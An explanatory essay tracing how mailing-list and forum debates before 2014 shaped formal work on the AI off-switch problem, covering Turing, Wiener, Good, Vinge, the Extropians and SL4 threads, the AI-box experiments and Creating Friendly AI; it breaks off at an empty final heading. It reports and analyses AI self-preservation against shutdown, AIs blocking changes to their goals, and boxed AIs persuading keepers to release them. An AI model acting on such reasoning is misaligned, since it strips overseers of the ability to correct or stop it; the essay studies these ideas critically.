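# How online debate before 2014 shaped the formal study of the AI off-switch problem

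## The off-switch problem and the people who first argued about it

The off-switch problem is how to build a capable AI system that lets people turn it off and neither resists nor manipulates them. An off switch, which many papers call a shutdown button, is any means people have of stopping the system, such as a button on a robot's back, a typed command or the building's power supply. The first formula for such a system dates from 2010. By then people had been arguing about the problem on mailing lists, forums and blogs for about fifteen years, and a few mathematicians had touched on it decades before that.

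The best-known example comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. His Scientific American article *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016) describes a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. If someone switches the robot off on the way, it can't fetch the coffee, so it has a strong incentive to disable its own switch, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct.

### How a goal becomes a reason to resist

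Decision theorists describe what an agent is after with a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher for the outcomes the agent prefers. Since most actions have uncertain results, the agent also needs a way to rank gambles. The expected utility of an action A is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability that A leads to it:

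EU(A) = Σ P(outcome, given A) × U(outcome)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the formula with an umbrella. The chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry while carrying an umbrella has a utility of 5, getting wet 0, and staying dry without one 10. Taking the umbrella scores 5 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so an agent that maximises expected utility takes it. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep the same ranking, but taking the umbrella scores 4 and leaving it scores 4.4, so the agent leaves it. The choice depends on the sizes of the gaps between the utilities as well as their order, and much of the later work on off switches consists of adjusting those gaps.

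Suppose the coffee robot's utility function assigns 1 to an outcome with coffee and 0 to an outcome without it, and gives no value to the robot's own survival. We can give the robot the choices that the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) uses in *The Shutdown Problem*, which are to leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. Suppose also that the robot always succeeds if it stays on, and that there is a 10% chance of a press if it leaves the button alone. Tampering with the button lowers this chance to 1% but takes a little time, which reduces utility by 0.02.

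| Action | Chance of a press | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Disable the switch | 0.01 | 0.99 − 0.02 = 0.97 |
| Bring about a press | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Disabling the switch comes out ahead. More generally, write *u* for the utility the agent expects if it stays on and *s* for the utility it expects if it shuts down. Let *g* be the chance of a press when the agent leaves the switch alone, *f* the smaller chance when it interferes, and *c* the cost of interfering. Interference has the higher expected utility whenever

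(*g* − *f*) × (*u* − *s*) > *c*.

Here the left side is 0.09 and the right side is 0.02. If *s* were larger than *u*, the agent would instead gain by getting someone to press the button. It gains nothing either way only when *u* and *s* are equal.

Staying switched on is an instrumental goal, meaning that an agent pursues it because it helps with almost any final goal. Steve Omohundro made this general case in his 2008 paper on the basic drives of AI systems.

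Many AI researchers find the argument unconvincing. In 2019 Russell debated it in a public comment thread with Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador. A forum post preserves the thread as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Russell described a toy model in which the only reward comes from coffee, a person has some chance of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Pressing the button carries no penalty (*c* = 0), so any chance of interruption is enough to make the robot press it. Russell called this result "a simple mathematical observation".

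Zador replied that real attacks on people are dangerous for the attacker because people retaliate, which amounts to saying that *c* is large. This is a fair point about violence, but it is weak when applied to quiet methods. Zador suggested a gentler strategy, an impenetrable force field around the off switch, which is exactly what Russell wanted to avoid.

LeCun first objected that the robot no longer has a reason to preserve itself once it has delivered the coffee. This is right for errands, since *u* then equals *s*, but it fails for goals with no end point, such as another commenter's example of making as much money as possible on the stock market. LeCun also thought that only very foolish engineers would leave safeguards out of the objective, much as only foolish ones would build a car without brakes. Russell answered that Facebook itself had maximised clicks and later reconsidered.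 LeCun may well be right that engineers would want a safeguard, but someone still has to write a term that provides it without spoiling the rest of the machine's behaviour, which is the off-switch problem again.

The most careful philosophical doubt comes from Thorstad (2026). *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* separates two claims that people often confuse: that something would help an agent reach its goals, and that the agent will therefore pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. An agent with many concerns has many entries under *c*. Thorstad's main target is the prediction that AI systems will seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently, which would take much more ruthlessness than avoiding a shutdown. The coffee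 argument survives the criticism as the claim that goals give an agent a reason to resist shutdown, and that the strength of this reason depends on everything else the agent values.

### Restraint and motivation

People who accept that the pressure exists have answered it in two ways, and the whole history of the problem runs between them.

Restraint leaves the AI's goals unchanged and tries to make resistance fail. One tool is the AI box, which isolates the system from the world and usually leaves it only a text channel to a person. Others are guards, tripwires and explosives next to the hardware. In the inequality above, restraint changes *f* and *c*. A good enough box keeps the chance of a press about the same whatever the AI attempts, and a guard with a detonator raises the penalty for trying. Motivation changes *u* and *s* instead, and aims to give the AI goals that leave it nothing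 to gain from resisting.

The two approaches fail differently. A box has to hold against every plan the system inside it can think of, so people should trust it less as the system becomes more capable. Russell dismisses the idea in one sentence of the *Scientific American* article, saying that nobody has yet built a firewall that is secure even against ordinary humans. Well-chosen goals would not become less reliable in this way as the system improves. But the people who choose the goals have to get them right, and if they don't, the box may be their only fallback.

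The motivational approach also has an ambitious and a modest version. The ambitious version is to give the AI human values, so that it shuts down because it wants what people want. Thornley thinks this could well remain too hard, since human preferences fit no simple formula and engineers have little idea what goes on inside the systems they train. The modest version changes only the AI's attitude to the switch and leaves most of its goals alone. Nearly all the mathematics of the off-switch problem concerns the modest version, while the early debates were mostly about boxes and the ambitious version.

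### Before the internet

On 15 May 1951 the BBC's Third Programme broadcast a talk by the mathematician Alan Turing, *Can digital computers think?* Near the end, Turing supposed that people might keep thinking machines subservient, for instance "by turning off the power at strategic moments". Even then, he said, we should feel greatly humbled as a species. Turing mentioned the switch to illustrate a point about human pride, and did not ask whether a machine might object to being turned off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) modelled a robot unsure what its user wants. They wrote of "Turing's idea" and asked how difficult it would be to implement, giving the remark more weight than Turing had.

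Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that a fast machine can do its damage before anyone understands what it is doing, so that "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". In one of his examples, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum output, and its owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The off-switch works, but the owner doesn't know in time to use it. Wiener concluded that people should make sure the purpose they put into such a machine is the one they really want, which is the motivation answer in outline. In the same article, he compares intelligent machines to slaves, whose owners want them to be both clever and obedient, and writes that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together."

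The statistician I. J. Good had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the war. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he argued that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual task would also outdo them at designing machines, and that each generation would then build a better one. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is awkwardly circular, because the advice on controlling the machine comes from the machine.

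Good returned to control in 1970 with a passage that anticipates much of the later debate. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early ideas that Luke Muehlhauser posted under a forum name, reprints it. Good wrote that some people suggested standing ready to cut the power. But the machine could recommend its own operators, ask for them to be well paid, and pick older men with no fear of losing their jobs. It could then replace them with robots, and have its opponents ridiculed and later imprisoned. In this account the machine gets its way by giving advice that people follow. Good concluded that people should keep an eye on the "motivation" of the machines, as they should with politicians. He had thus compared restraint with motivation in print, and preferred motivation, more than twenty years before anyone argued about AI boxes on a mailing list.

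Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, argued against confining superhuman machines in a 1993 talk at a NASA symposium. The nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler had proposed constraining such machines with physical barriers or built-in rules, so that people could examine their results and use them safely. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) called confinement "intrinsically impractical" and asked the reader to imagine being locked at home by masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would have a year to think for every half-minute of the masters' time. Vinge had little doubt that, after some years of thought, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. He also rejected built-in rules, because rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine weaker, and competition would favour the more dangerous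 kind.

Vinge's prisoner is human and so wants to get out of a locked house, but the passage doesn't explain why a machine would want to. Good's passage also gives no reason why its machine takes steps against being switched off. The coffee argument supplies the missing reason.

### The forums, and what counts as influence

After Vinge, the discussion moved online. The Extropians mailing list, for enthusiasts of radical technology, had started in 1991, and lukeprog credits it with ideas that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and others later developed in public. Yudkowsky started SL4, a smaller list about superhuman intelligence and its consequences, at the start of the 2000s. Overcoming Bias, a blog on human reasoning where Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson did much of the writing, followed in 2006. LessWrong, a community forum, grew out of it in 2009.

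Two organisations employed many of the people involved. Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, a research non-profit, in 2000. It renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The Singularity Institute dismissed the "robot rebellion" as science fiction and saw the danger in an AI's indifference to people, since it may have other uses for the scarce resources they need. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University in 2005, and it closed in 2024.

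We can tell that arguments in these places shaped the academic papers from citations, from testimony by people who took part, and from cases where the person who argued on the forum also wrote the paper. Resemblance alone is not enough, because people reinvent ideas. For example, Thornley remarks in a footnote that if researchers can offer only agents that shut down reliably, developers may choose agents that are merely useful. This is close to what Vinge told the NASA symposium about competition thirty-one years earlier, but Thornley cites no source in the footnote. Thornley may have read Vinge, or may simply have thought about the same incentives.

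Citations are also limited as evidence of influence. Russell's *Scientific American* article quotes Wiener's warning about purposes, so the link is certain. But the quotation has an ellipsis in place of Wiener's reason why people cannot interfere with the machine, which is that it acts too fast for them. Without that reason, the sentence fits a machine that stops people from switching it off, which is not what Wiener was describing.

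The surviving record is also uneven. lukeprog reported that discussions on the Extropians' list from before 1998 were private. The programmer Wei Dai pointed out that the archive contained posts from 1996 and 1997, and lukeprog conceded that the year was probably wrong. The archive has nothing from the list's first five years, so an argument first made there in those years can now be traced only through the memories of people who read it.

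## 1994–2002: can a superhuman AI be kept in a box?

*Potentially Runaway Technologies*, a page of online notes from October 1994, calls pulling the plug "the crudest form of human control" and adds that this might require "nuking the machines". It raises the questions of whether any technology could escape even that, and whether any could leave people with the plug as their only remaining control. Its list of candidates includes artificial intelligence, nanotechnology and nuclear power.

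Five years later, people on the Extropians list still disagreed about whether there was anything to worry about. One contributor had suggested hard-wiring something like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics into every AI and running it in a sandbox, a closed-off part of a computer from which a program can't affect anything else. In a post of 24 November, Rob Harris (1999) argued that this missed the point, because a program has only the motives its builder gives it. Someone might build one that tries to survive, he wrote, but it would be useless and would survive only "until I pull the plug". He thought only "a complete idiot" would build a program that threatened humanity, and that such a person could more easily make a bomb. LeCun made much the same argument to Russell twenty years later, with no sign of having read Harris.

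Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: AI*, answered within three hours. He agreed that builders have to tell a system what to do and can't just list what it must not do. But he disputed Harris's account of self-improving AI as a form of evolution.

### The persuasion argument

An off switch only works if someone is willing to use it. In December 1999 Ken Clements told the list that he and others had tried to think of ways to prevent a runaway AI, and had found a way around every one. Yudkowsky replied on 13 December that the problem looks worse the smarter you are. In *Re: purpose of AIs* (1999), he imagined facing an AI with sixteen times the processing power of a human and four times the intelligence of the cleverest person on the list. The AI runs on an isolated computer and can only output text on a screen. Yudkowsky is its keeper, armed with a sledgehammer and at first absolutely determined not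 to release it.

He thought he knew enough about the mind to resist direct arguments and to notice if something odd was happening to his thinking. If he noticed in time, he could smash the machine. The AI would therefore have to change his mind in steps too small to notice, until he lost the will to destroy it. With an AI only somewhat smarter than people, this might be "a fair fight", though he expected to lose eventually if he kept talking. He saw no hope against a Power, the list's word for a vastly superhuman mind.

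The off switch in this story works, since a sledgehammer will stop any computer, but the person holding it is the weak point. Good's machine of 1970 had got round its operators by choosing them, and Vinge's prisoner by giving them advice. Yudkowsky described an attack on the keeper's resolve. His only evidence was his own estimate of how well he would hold out, which is a weak basis for estimating the odds against a mind nobody has met.

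Ross Finlayson (1999) replied about an hour later, in *Re: purpose of AIs*, with ordinary security measures. Finlayson wanted people to monitor an AI more closely as it grew more powerful, check everything it sent out, and give it the same access controls as a human. If it turned out to be bad for humanity, they could stop its program, though they would have to do so on every computer running it. Finlayson accepted that an AI might persuade someone to let it out of the box, and suggested keeping it out of sensitive places afterwards. That would limit the damage from one persuaded keeper, but people would have to guard those places too, and the AI could also try to persuade them.

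The following autumn James Rogers proposed limiting the AI's computing resources. Rogers argued that an AI has to obey the laws of physics and mathematics, so people could hold it below its potential until they had other safeguards ready. Rogers thought even a constrained AI would be useful enough to help pay for moving people off the planet, and wanted to be a safe distance away when someone removed the constraints.

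Dan Fabulich replied on 2 October 2000, in *Re: Let's hear Eugene's ideas*, that an AI markedly smarter than people could persuade them to let it out (Fabulich, 2000). He thought this especially likely once its arguments reached the wider public. He expected a liberal democracy to find it hard to keep a prisoner locked up forever while it begged for a little monitored access, such as a web browser. People could instead cut off all communication, he wrote, but the AI would then be no more useful than "a giant space heater", and they might as well terminate it.

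The point about the space heater is the best in the exchange. People build a boxed AI to get information from it, and it can send arguments through the same channel. But Fabulich's reply doesn't fully answer Rogers's proposal, because the persuasion argument applies only to an AI much smarter than its keepers, and Rogers wanted to withhold the resources that would make it that smart. The plan's weakness is that people would have to keep withholding them, even though every extra computer would make the AI more useful.

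### The case for letting the AI out

Yudkowsky ended his December 1999 post by saying that in real life he would let the AI out immediately, "because I'm its friend", and that this was "the correct thing to do". That claim seems strange compared with his later work. At the time, he thought an AI could persuade its keeper to release it and that the keeper should agree.

The second claim rested on the assumption that enough intelligence leads to good values. In a March 1999 thread about whom to trust with becoming superintelligent, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)* that he would do nothing irrevocable without enough superintelligence to reach "the same truth" whatever ideas he had started with. In January 1999, another member had suggested that a sane AI would threaten humanity more than an insane one, because human cultures are insane. Yudkowsky (1999) replied in *Re: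 Singularity: Just Say No!* that if things were really that bad, he would side with the AIs.

Yudkowsky also rejected the idea that an AI would necessarily care about staying alive. In the August 1999 thread *Re: IA vs. AI*, a member who used the name den Otter wrote that survival is "the basic prerequisite for everything else". This claim, made nine years before Omohundro's paper, is close to what researchers now call an instrumental goal. Yudkowsky replied that it was wrong and that selfishness was a "wholly human emotion". He was right that a machine need not have that emotion, but the coffee robot has a reason to protect its off switch without it.

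On 12 December, the day before the sledgehammer post, Yudkowsky told the list that the AI "is a better judge than we are". A couple of hours later, Kate Riley (1999) asked in *Re: purpose of AIs* how people would find out when the AI was mistaken if they always assumed it was the best judge. Riley also asked whether Yudkowsky would fight an AI that decided the human race should not exist, or lay down his life because it was smarter.

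Yudkowsky was less certain than his slogans suggest. In the March post, he allowed that even very advanced minds might depend on how they started out. A year later, *Re: Otter vs. Yudkowsky* (2000) summarized his dispute with den Otter and reported that both considered AI motivations "a coinflip". Both also thought that nobody could coerce a sufficiently advanced mind, even by writing its source code. In a January 2000 post, Yudkowsky argued that without superintelligence, people would be "wiped out by a nanowar", a war fought with nanotechnology.

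These beliefs make the case for release partly a gamble, and we can work out what an off switch would add to it. Let *p* be the chance that a superintelligence turns out benevolent, and *q* the chance that humanity survives without one. Count survival as 1 and extinction as 0. Building the AI and releasing it then has an expected utility of *p*, while never building it has *q*. If *p* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.1, release wins easily. Now suppose people can recognise a malevolent AI in time, switch it off and go back to living without one. The expected utility of building it becomes

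*p* + (1 − *p*) × *q* = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55.

The switch adds only 0.05 because the people who use it go back to a world that is probably doomed anyway. If *q* were 0.9, the switch would add 0.45. The numbers are illustrative, but they show why someone who expected a nanowar could consider an off switch a minor matter, even before asking whether it would work.

Yudkowsky later gave up the assumption about values. In 2016 he asked the economist Bryan Caplan which premises of the argument for AI risk Caplan denied, and Caplan (2016) reproduced the list. The list includes the premises that AIs are "not automatically nice" and that "moral internalism is false". Moral internalism is the view that recognising a moral truth is enough to motivate whoever recognises it, so if it is false, an AI could know what is right without being motivated to do it.

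The change also affected what Yudkowsky could conclude if an AI persuaded its keeper to release it. In 1999 he could take this as a sign that the keeper had reasoned well. By July 2002 he was warning people who planned to hold an AI until it convinced them of its good intentions that it could "hack into" their minds whatever security they had. He still argued that an AI could talk its way out, but he no longer had his earlier reason for welcoming that.

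### A question about the off switch

In November 2000, in a joking thread on the list, Spike Jones asked the Singularity Institute a "semi-serious" question. He said that nanotechnology enthusiasts such as Drexler discussed safeguards whenever they spoke in public. He asked what the institute's equivalent was, and whether some technology would let its staff "hit the off switch if something goes awry".

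Brian Atkins, a director of the institute, replied on 6 November that an off switch was "not currently in the plans", though one might become more possible later. In *Re: Humor*, Atkins (2000) said the main intention was to reduce all possible risks before hitting the "on switch". He argued that the institute had perfect control over the starting conditions and could run simulations to see how things might develop. He also promised a paper on safety, presumably *Creating Friendly AI*, which came out in 2001.

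Atkins described the work as conceptual or even "pre-conceptual", so his answer is hardly a considered policy against off switches, and he didn't mention persuasion as a reason. But his answer did put all the safety work before the AI was started. Riley's question applies here too, because such a plan gives people no way to act on a mistake they discover once the AI is running.

### The AI-box experiments

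By 2002 Yudkowsky had heard many people propose sealed hardware with a single text channel, and many of them said they could always refuse to open it. He started offering them a bet. He would play the AI in a private text chat lasting at least two hours, and the doubter would play the gatekeeper, the person who can decide to release it. The gatekeeper could resolve beforehand to believe anything, as strongly as they liked, and would receive $10 if the AI was still in the box at the end.

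*AI-Box Experiments* (Yudkowsky, 2002) announced the results of two sessions to the Extropians on 6 July and linked to the SL4 posts where they had appeared. His LessWrong essay *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!* (2008) described three more sessions.

| Session | Gatekeeper | Stake | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2002 | Nathan Russell | Yudkowsky pays $10 if he fails | AI released |
| July 2002 | David McFadzean | Yudkowsky pays $20 if he fails | AI released |
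| Three later sessions, by 2008 | Not named in the essay | Gatekeepers offered thousands of dollars if they released the AI | One release, then two refusals |

The first two sessions had only two rules, the minimum time and secrecy. After the second, Yudkowsky wrote a full protocol for anyone who wanted to repeat the test. The claim under dispute was that a "transhuman", or superhuman, mind could take over a human one through a text-only terminal. To win, the AI player had to get the gatekeeper to release it voluntarily. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing "You are out" or exploiting a technical loophole didn't count. The AI player could promise the gatekeeper anything inside the story but could not offer real money or make real threats. Yudkowsky said he had kept to these limits in both 2002 sessions.

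The gatekeeper had to keep talking for the agreed time, but could resist by logic, illogic or flat refusal, could drop out of character, and had the final word in any dispute about the rules. The gatekeeper could not consult friends and had to accept the AI player's account of any test. If the gatekeeper demanded a cure for cancer, for example, the AI player would say that it had provided one, and both players would treat the cure as real.

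Both sides could reveal only the outcome. When a list member called Zero Powers asked to see the conversations, Yudkowsky said he didn't want readers to claim that what they read wouldn't have convinced them. He thought supporters of the box would find it harder to dismiss the result if they didn't know what had happened to the gatekeeper. He also didn't want anyone else to know "the human root password".

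### What the sessions are worth as evidence

Michael Wiik called the experiment ridiculous and wrote that the person playing the AI might lie, starting with the promise to follow the protocol. Yudkowsky replied on 7 July that cheating would achieve nothing without the gatekeeper's consent, since only the gatekeeper could announce a release. He said that people kept telling him they couldn't imagine anything even a superhuman AI could say that would convince them to release it, and that he wanted the experiment to show they were wrong.

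For that purpose, a small sample isn't a serious problem. If one person sincerely says that nothing could persuade them, then changes their mind within hours, that is enough to show that such confidence can be misplaced. Yudkowsky argued in the 2008 essay that someone who can't think of a convincing argument has only failed to find one so far. The two sessions of 2002 support this modest point, but the evidence is limited because the conversations were unrecorded.

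In *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, Hal Finney (2002) admired the results and said he would never have believed that two hours of talk could overturn a firm commitment, but he questioned how sincere the gatekeepers' commitment had been. They said they were committed, yet nobody knew why they wanted to keep the AI in or what they thought would happen if they let it out. Finney proposed that each gatekeeper first hold a public conversation in which other people could ask about this and suggest reasons for refusing to release the AI. Yudkowsky called the point "very interesting" and promised to suggest such a conversation next time. He also noted that the session with McFadzean had lasted around four hours, not two.

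Finney's proposal would have made the results more convincing while keeping the transcripts secret. Yudkowsky added it to his protocol page, but his account of the later sessions mentions no public questioning. In those sessions he also broke his stated policy of testing only people who advocated keeping an AI in a box and couldn't imagine being persuaded to let it out. He wrote that the new gatekeepers seemed merely curious and that the money had tempted him. He stopped after the two losses because he didn't like the person he became when he started to lose.

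The results changed when larger sums were at stake. Earlier, a gatekeeper who gave in lost the chance of $10 or $20, but now one could lose thousands. Three sessions are too few to show that the money made the difference. But a gatekeeper with a lot to lose has a reason to refuse that doesn't depend on the story, and Finney suspected that the first two lacked such a reason. The gatekeeper of an actual AI would have far more to lose than money, but perhaps also more to gain if the AI could really cure cancer.

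Using a human in place of the AI makes the test lopsided. If the human gets out, a superhuman mind should be able to as well, but supporters of the persuasion argument can dismiss a human's failure because a superhuman mind might still succeed. Yudkowsky told Anders Sandberg that if the AI's side had turned out to have no chance of winning, this would have been "a fair answer to the question". But Yudkowsky's failure would not have shown that a much smarter mind would fail too.

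The rules also help the person playing the AI in ways a real AI could not count on. A real AI would have to produce the cancer cure, and its keepers could check it. More importantly for the off-switch problem, the protocol bars the gatekeeper from threatening to destroy the hardware if the AI argues for its freedom, at least until the minimum time has passed. Yudkowsky's best defence in 1999 had been the sledgehammer. The rule makes sense in a test of persuasion, which would otherwise end in the first minute, but it means the protocol tests a box whose keeper cannot use the off switch for the first two hours.

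Secrecy is the biggest weakness of these experiments as evidence. The outcomes rest on the participants' word, and nobody else can judge whether what persuaded these gatekeepers would persuade the keepers of a real AI. Yudkowsky had a good reason for the secrecy rule, because people convince themselves in hindsight that they would have resisted. But the rule also prevents anyone from learning how to train better gatekeepers, which would be the main practical use of the results. The protocol page calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", which seems right.

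### The keeper as part of the system

Colin Hales doubted that a boxed AI could talk its way out. In *RE: AI-Box Experiments*, posted on 7 July 2002, he compared a boxed AI to someone learning the piano by correspondence, without ever having touched or heard one. He argued that an AI that understood its jailer well enough to argue its way out must have learned about people by living among them, and so "would never be in the bottle in the first place" (Hales, 2002).

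Yudkowsky mostly agreed, but pointed out that people might train an AI with outside exposure and box it afterwards, or seal off a whole laboratory. He thought the question would be moot if someone could "clearly demonstrate" that humans couldn't keep the AI in, but two sessions had not shown this. His first reply has held up better, because language models have learned a great deal about how people think and argue from text alone, and their developers can put them behind any barrier they like after training.

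In the next post, Hales wrote that isolation itself would teach the AI bad lessons, much as prisons do, and was "a recipe to construct an AI worth fearing". Hales wanted the AI out of the box from the first day so that it could learn niceness from people who were open with it, but admitted that everyone would die if this failed. Like Yudkowsky's 1999 answer, this one depends on the AI's motivation, but here the good values come from upbringing rather than intelligence.

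Sandberg (2002), in *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, suggested adding more gatekeepers in a role-playing version with a committee or an audience. He joked that it might be too easy, since his own gaming group had just accepted a proposal from a disreputable "posthuman". Yudkowsky asked him to report any such session as role-play, where both sides should have a fair chance of winning. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) counts both men among the list's very influential participants. Sandberg later co-wrote an academic paper on oracle AI, an AI built only to answer questions, so he took part in both the forum debate and the formal work.

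A committee makes persuasion harder but not impossible. A box was supposed to stop the AI from lowering *f*, the chance in the coffee robot's inequality that the switch is pressed when the AI interferes. But as long as the AI can talk to the people who would press the switch, *f* depends on what they come to believe. The cost of interfering, *c*, is also very small, because the AI can influence its keepers while answering their questions, so even a slight effect on their judgement could be worth it to the AI. This argument doesn't depend on what happened in the secret sessions. An off-switch design therefore has to cover the AI's influence on the people who hold the switch as well as its access to the hardware.

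## 2001–2008: from locking the AI in to choosing its goals

In June 2001, between Yudkowsky's sledgehammer post and his first AI-box session, the Singularity Institute published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, his nearly book-length plan for an AI that people would not have to stop by force. Yudkowsky (2001) used the name "Friendly AI" for systems that can make plans in the real world and that benefit people without harming them. He ruled out any safeguard that works only while the AI has limited intelligence or false beliefs, because it would later fail completely. He also thought it prudent to assume that people cannot constrain an AI by force, so safety would have to depend on the AI's goals rather than on boxes and guards.

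Yudkowsky discussed one tool of restraint, a tamper-proof "flight recorder" that logs everything going into the AI so that people can reconstruct its state at any past moment. Verifying the whole log would take as much computing as the AI had used since it was first switched on. He expected the recorder to relieve the programmers' anxiety far more than it reduced the risk. A less demanding option was for the AI to help build a permanent, readable log of its own thoughts, which would expose any later intention to hide them. This log would restrain an AI that later went wrong, but only if the AI had cooperated in building it.

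### Goals as hypotheses

Suppose an AI has three top-level goals, G1, G2 and G3, and its programmers want to delete G3. The AI judges the change by its current goals, which still include G3. Its future self would pursue all three goals if it blocked the change, but only two if it allowed it. It therefore blocks the change, for the same reason that the coffee robot protects its off switch.

Lower-level goals don't cause this trouble. The AI pursues a subgoal only because it believes the subgoal leads to something it wants. If new evidence shows that it doesn't, the AI loses nothing by dropping it. Yudkowsky proposed treating the top-level goals the same way, and called this external reference semantics. The AI's description of its goals becomes a hypothesis, possibly wrong or incomplete, about something outside the AI, which he called Friendliness. A programmer's correction is then information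 about what the AI is already trying to achieve.

He compared this with two simpler designs. An AI that tries to satisfy whatever its concept of Friendliness happens to contain can succeed by replacing the contents with something easier to satisfy. An AI that tries to satisfy the present description won't cheat in this way, but it will defend the description against its own programmers. An AI that aims at the thing in the outside world that the description approximates has no reason to do either. Alex_Altair writes in *Creating Friendly AI*, a wiki summary of the book, that an AI needs this feature as soon as it can resist changes to its goals or form the idea of protecting them.

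What the programmers say counts as evidence because the AI believes they are usually right. In Yudkowsky's example, the AI considers 100,000 possible worlds. Action X is Friendly in 90,000 of them and unFriendly in the rest.

| What the programmer says | Worlds where X is Friendly | Worlds where X is unFriendly | Chance that X is Friendly, given this response |
|---|---|---|---|
| "X is Friendly" | 72,000 | 100 | 99.86% |
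| "X is unFriendly" | 9 | 9,000 | 0.10% |
| Nothing | 17,991 | 900 | 95.24% |

A single objection is enough to overturn a belief the AI held with 90% confidence. If X is the act of keeping G3, an AI that hears the objection no longer has a reason to block G3's deletion.

The AI also has a reason to let people keep correcting it. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that is unsure which of two versions of Friendliness is right. It has a 90% chance of choosing correctly if it asks the programmers and a 50% chance if it doesn't, so silencing them would make it less likely to achieve its own goal. The off-switch game of 2016 uses uncertainty about human preferences in much the same way.

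All of this depends on how far the AI trusts its programmers. If it thought they objected to Friendly and unFriendly actions equally often, an objection would not change its 90% estimate. At first, the AI trusts the programmers because they told it they are reliable. Yudkowsky admitted that this is circular but didn't think the problem was fatal. He also warned that merely attaching numbers to goals achieves little. "Calling this quantitative strength a 'probability' doesn't make it one," he wrote. If a typed message can raise or lower the number, the AI may end up pursuing the messages themselves.

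### Mistakes in the design itself

Yudkowsky illustrated the dangers with four short scenes in which a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and the AI concludes that it should turn the universe into copies of the programmer. In the first scene, the AI refuses to revise its goals because doing so would make the copies less likely. In the second, the programmers have given it the higher goal of maximising the programmer's satisfaction with its goals. It accepts the programmer's complaint and decides to rewire the programmer's brain to maximise that satisfaction.

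In the third scene, the AI accepts the correction properly but has already transformed the Midwest. It asks first only in the fourth scene, having learned that a ten-second delay does much less harm than destroying the Midwest by mistake. This is the worry Wiener raised in 1960, since willingness to accept correction doesn't help if the AI acts before anyone can correct it.

The third AI is better than the first two because it has what Yudkowsky called causal validity semantics. It treats its own design as the result of a chain of causes that starts with its programmers' intentions. He compared this to typing the word "friendly". If a stray *q* appears after the *r*, the typist deletes it because they did not intend to type it. Similarly, a bug in the AI's code or a badly conceived goal system is an accident that happened between the programmers' intentions and the finished AI. The AI can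 therefore recognise mistakes in its own design and help to repair them. The programmers could even say that they should never have given it causal validity semantics, and ideally it would rewrite itself accordingly.

### The conversation with Aileen

A year later, a member of the SL4 list who used the name Anand asked what the theory depended on and how it might fail. Yudkowsky replied on 23 June 2002 with a long imaginary conversation between a programmer and an AI called Aileen.

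The programmer begins with the four scenes. In each one, the programmer is horrified and the AI cannot see what is missing from its own design. Aileen should therefore treat a programmer's horror as a sign, though not proof, of a mistake in its design. Selfish programmers, for example, might be horrified that their AI had become altruistic, and the AI would then be wiser than they are. The test is whether the programmers would change their minds if they became more intelligent. But until Aileen is well beyond human intelligence, it should assume that horrified programmers are probably right, even if this seems impossible.

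When Aileen asks for a justification, the programmer answers that people can probably recover from the error if Aileen goes along with programmers who are wrong, but not if it refuses programmers who are right.

Yudkowsky gave no numbers, but we can write the argument as an inequality. Let *r* be the chance that the programmers are right, *K* the loss if Aileen refuses them when they are right, and *L* the loss if it obeys them when they are wrong. Obeying has the smaller expected loss whenever

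*r* × *K* > (1 − *r*) × *L*.

If *K* is a hundred times *L*, Aileen should obey unless it thinks the chance that the programmers are right is below 1/101, or about 1%.

Aileen then finds the weakness in this argument. The mistakes of the AIs in the four scenes followed from the foundations of their reasoning. In their position, Aileen would also be sure of being right, which amounts to setting *r* close to zero. Aileen can help build safeguards in advance, but it can't make itself obey in such a case without distorting its rules of reasoning.

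The programmer first suggests that Aileen always leave some probability that any statement is false. Aileen replies that such general doubt gives it little reason to trust the programmers over itself. The programmer then suggests that all of Aileen's reasoning depends on what the programmers intended, and that if Aileen really has found a mistake of theirs, it will probably still be able to see it after cooperating for a while. Aileen accepts this. It also concludes, and the programmer agrees, that the programmers are more likely to be wrong if they start contradicting their earlier advice about mistakes to win its agreement.

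The conversation is a very early account of why an AI might defer to people it disagrees with. Aileen's objection is the strongest part, and the answer to it is less convincing. Yudkowsky wrote both sides, so Aileen's acceptance is no evidence of whether a real system would accept the argument. The last concession also leaves Aileen to judge when the programmers have stopped being trustworthy. That would protect it from corrupt programmers, but an AI with a faulty design could use the same test to dismiss honest ones.

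In the same post, Yudkowsky wrote that the AI might eventually stop letting the programmers switch off nine-tenths of its Friendliness content, so they would have to run such tests in the AI's imagination. He saw this as a sign of how hard the design would be to break, but to someone trying to switch the AI off, it looks a lot like resistance.

### What a formal model would have needed

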